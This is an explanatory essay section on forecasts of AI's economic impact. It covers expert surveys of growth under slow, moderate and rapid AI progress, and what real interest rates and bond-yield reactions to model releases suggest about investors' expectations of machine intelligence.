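The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether an employer had adopted AI. This suggests that something else, such as weaker demand, may account for part of the American decline too.

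### What 560 people forecast

We can't learn from past data what will happen if AI systems become much more capable, so Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast it. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Most invited experts did not take part, so those who did may not be typical. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this changed the results little.

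Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI systems might be able to do by 2030, at the same cost and reliability as people.

- With slow progress, AI systems could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, they could do almost all such jobs that take five days, and taxis could drive themselves anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, they would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, compress years of research into months or days, and control robots that could help in any home or factory.

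On average, the economists gave these outcomes probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The rapid outcome is close to machine intelligence as defined at the start. Yet the median economist expected that outcome to raise American growth in the late 2040s only from 2.5% to 3.5% a year.

| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–49 | If progress is rapid | Low and high forecasts if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
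| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Proven forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The last column gives the medians of respondents' own 10th and 90th percentile forecasts. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the median in every group is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

A forecast of steady 2.5% growth is more optimistic than it sounds, because the American workforce will grow more slowly in future. The two official long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues cite for the same period are 1.3% and 1.6%. Growth of 2.5% would require productivity to rise faster than it does now, and the economists expect total factor productivity growth to increase from about 1.0% to 1.5% a year.

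One extra percentage point of annual growth looks low even by the standards of people who stress bottlenecks. In the economists' forecasts, rapid progress leaves American output 25% higher in 2050 than it would otherwise be. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 60% when machines do all labour with infinite productivity and $\sigma$ is 0.3. For 25% to be right, firms would have to adopt the machines slowly, or people would have to keep doing many of the essential tasks.

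The economists expect slow adoption. They estimate that workers used generative AI in about 3% of working hours in 2024, and their median forecast for 2030 is 10%, or 24% if progress is rapid. If AI saves 27% of the time in those hours, the figure Acemoglu used, a rise from 3% to 24% would increase output per hour by about 6% by 2030, or one percentage point a year. Their forecasts of labour productivity growth differ by about that much, at 3.2% a year with rapid progress and 2.0% overall. To explain their forecasts, they mention the decades that electricity and computers took to spread, along with ageing, trade wars and shortages of chips and power. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* adds that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it. That is a reason for caution, but the same reasoning would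 have led an observer in 1750 to rule out industrial growth.

Since the survey closed, Anthropic has reported that AI systems now do far more of its research and often choose better next steps than people do. Respondents might therefore give rapid progress a higher probability if asked today. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 did give it a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

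### Why the forecasters disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation in forecasts of growth | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 79% |
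| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the level of progress | 5% |
| Disagreement about the level of progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy therefore mattered about 50 times as much as disagreement about AI. Two economists who both expect rapid AI progress may still differ on how quickly firms will adopt AI or whether displaced workers will find new jobs, and both are usually very unsure of their answers.

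The 50-to-1 ratio is probably too high. People may interpret "rapid progress" differently, and those who expect AI far beyond that description have no separate category to choose. The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about the economy. But the economists' median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so merging them can't explain most of the result.

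Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate. The survey compares economists with one another, but the sharpest disagreement is between economists who expect 3.5% growth and people who expect 30%. Few of the second group took part. Karger and colleagues also suspect that showing respondents charts of past growth kept their forecasts close to it.

### What interest rates could reveal

Survey respondents lose little if they are wrong, but investors lose money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. (Halperin is also a co-author of the survey.)

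People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead by then also have less reason to save, because they won't be able to spend the money. Both groups lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. Long-term rates should therefore rise as soon as investors expect machine intelligence to either enrich people or kill them. Very productive machines would also raise rates because firms would pay more to borrow money to buy them. Share prices are harder to interpret because they depend on which companies make the profits, and because higher interest rates tend to lower them.

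In the standard model, the real interest rate is

$$r=\rho+\gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With $\gamma$ at 1, the value for Hanson's investors, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise interest rates by 28 percentage points.

Investors who merely consider such growth possible would demand much less. Suppose they think there is a probability $p$ that money repaid in $T$ years will be almost worthless to them, because they will be either extremely rich or dead. The yearly rate on a loan of that length then rises by roughly

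$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

A 10% chance of a regime change within 30 years adds 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate on a 30-year bond, a 25% chance adds about 1 point, and a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. So interest rates can provide evidence against a widespread belief that such a change is likely, but they can hardly show whether investors give it a 10% chance.

Chow and colleagues first argued in January 2023, when real interest rates were low, that investors did not expect machine intelligence within 30 years. Rates have risen a good deal since then.

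### Real rates in November 2026

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 these bonds yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the ten-year bonds sold at auction four days earlier at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

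There are more ordinary explanations for the one-point rise than a change in expectations about AI. American consumer prices had risen by 3.8% over the year to October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. Governments and technology firms were also borrowing heavily, and building data centres can push up interest rates even if nobody expects a regime change. If AI explained the entire rise, the formula would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of extreme wealth or death within ten years by about ten percentage points, which would be a remarkable change in a single year.

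Yields also move too much from week to week for small changes to mean anything. Treasury figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) show that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November. About half of that rise had disappeared a week later.

Comparing bonds of different lengths is more informative, because the central bank mainly affects short-term rates. The November yields imply average real rates of about 2.6% for the next five years, 3.0% for the five after that and 3.4% for the following twenty. If most investors expected explosive growth to begin in the late 2030s, the 3.4% figure should be far higher. The gentle rise may not reflect growth expectations at all, since investors usually want extra yield for holding longer bonds.

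A high real yield also doesn't guarantee that fast growth will follow. The ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the internet boom. Many investors then expected computers and the internet to bring lasting fast growth, but they didn't. Today's yield is well below that record.

### How bond yields respond to new AI models

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest movements in the longest-term bonds. Yields should have risen if each release made investors expect machine intelligence sooner. In a standard model, the fall means that investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely.

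The result counts against the idea that investors were gradually recognizing the importance of machine intelligence in those years. But a price changes only when news differs from what investors expected, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected a better one. There were few major releases in the period, and other news moved yields in the same weeks. The study also ends before AI systems could do long tasks on their own.

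### Could investors be wrong?

Bond prices reflect the views of pension funds, banks and foreign governments, few of which have studied AI closely. Investors have been slow to react to unfamiliar risks before. American share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, nearly four weeks after China locked down Wuhan.

Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who knew better than the market could make money. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%, so an investor who bets against such bonds before other people change their minds will profit. This is a serious argument against the view that machine intelligence is both near and obvious. It is weaker against the view that only a small group has noticed it is near, because betting against government bonds costs money every month and the group could run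 out of money before it is proved right.

The theory also depends on bond buyers expecting to share in the gains. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall as machines get cheaper, while the owners of capital grow richer. A worker who expects that future has good reason to save more, since savings might soon be her only source of income. If enough people saved more for this reason, the prospect of machine intelligence could lower interest rates.
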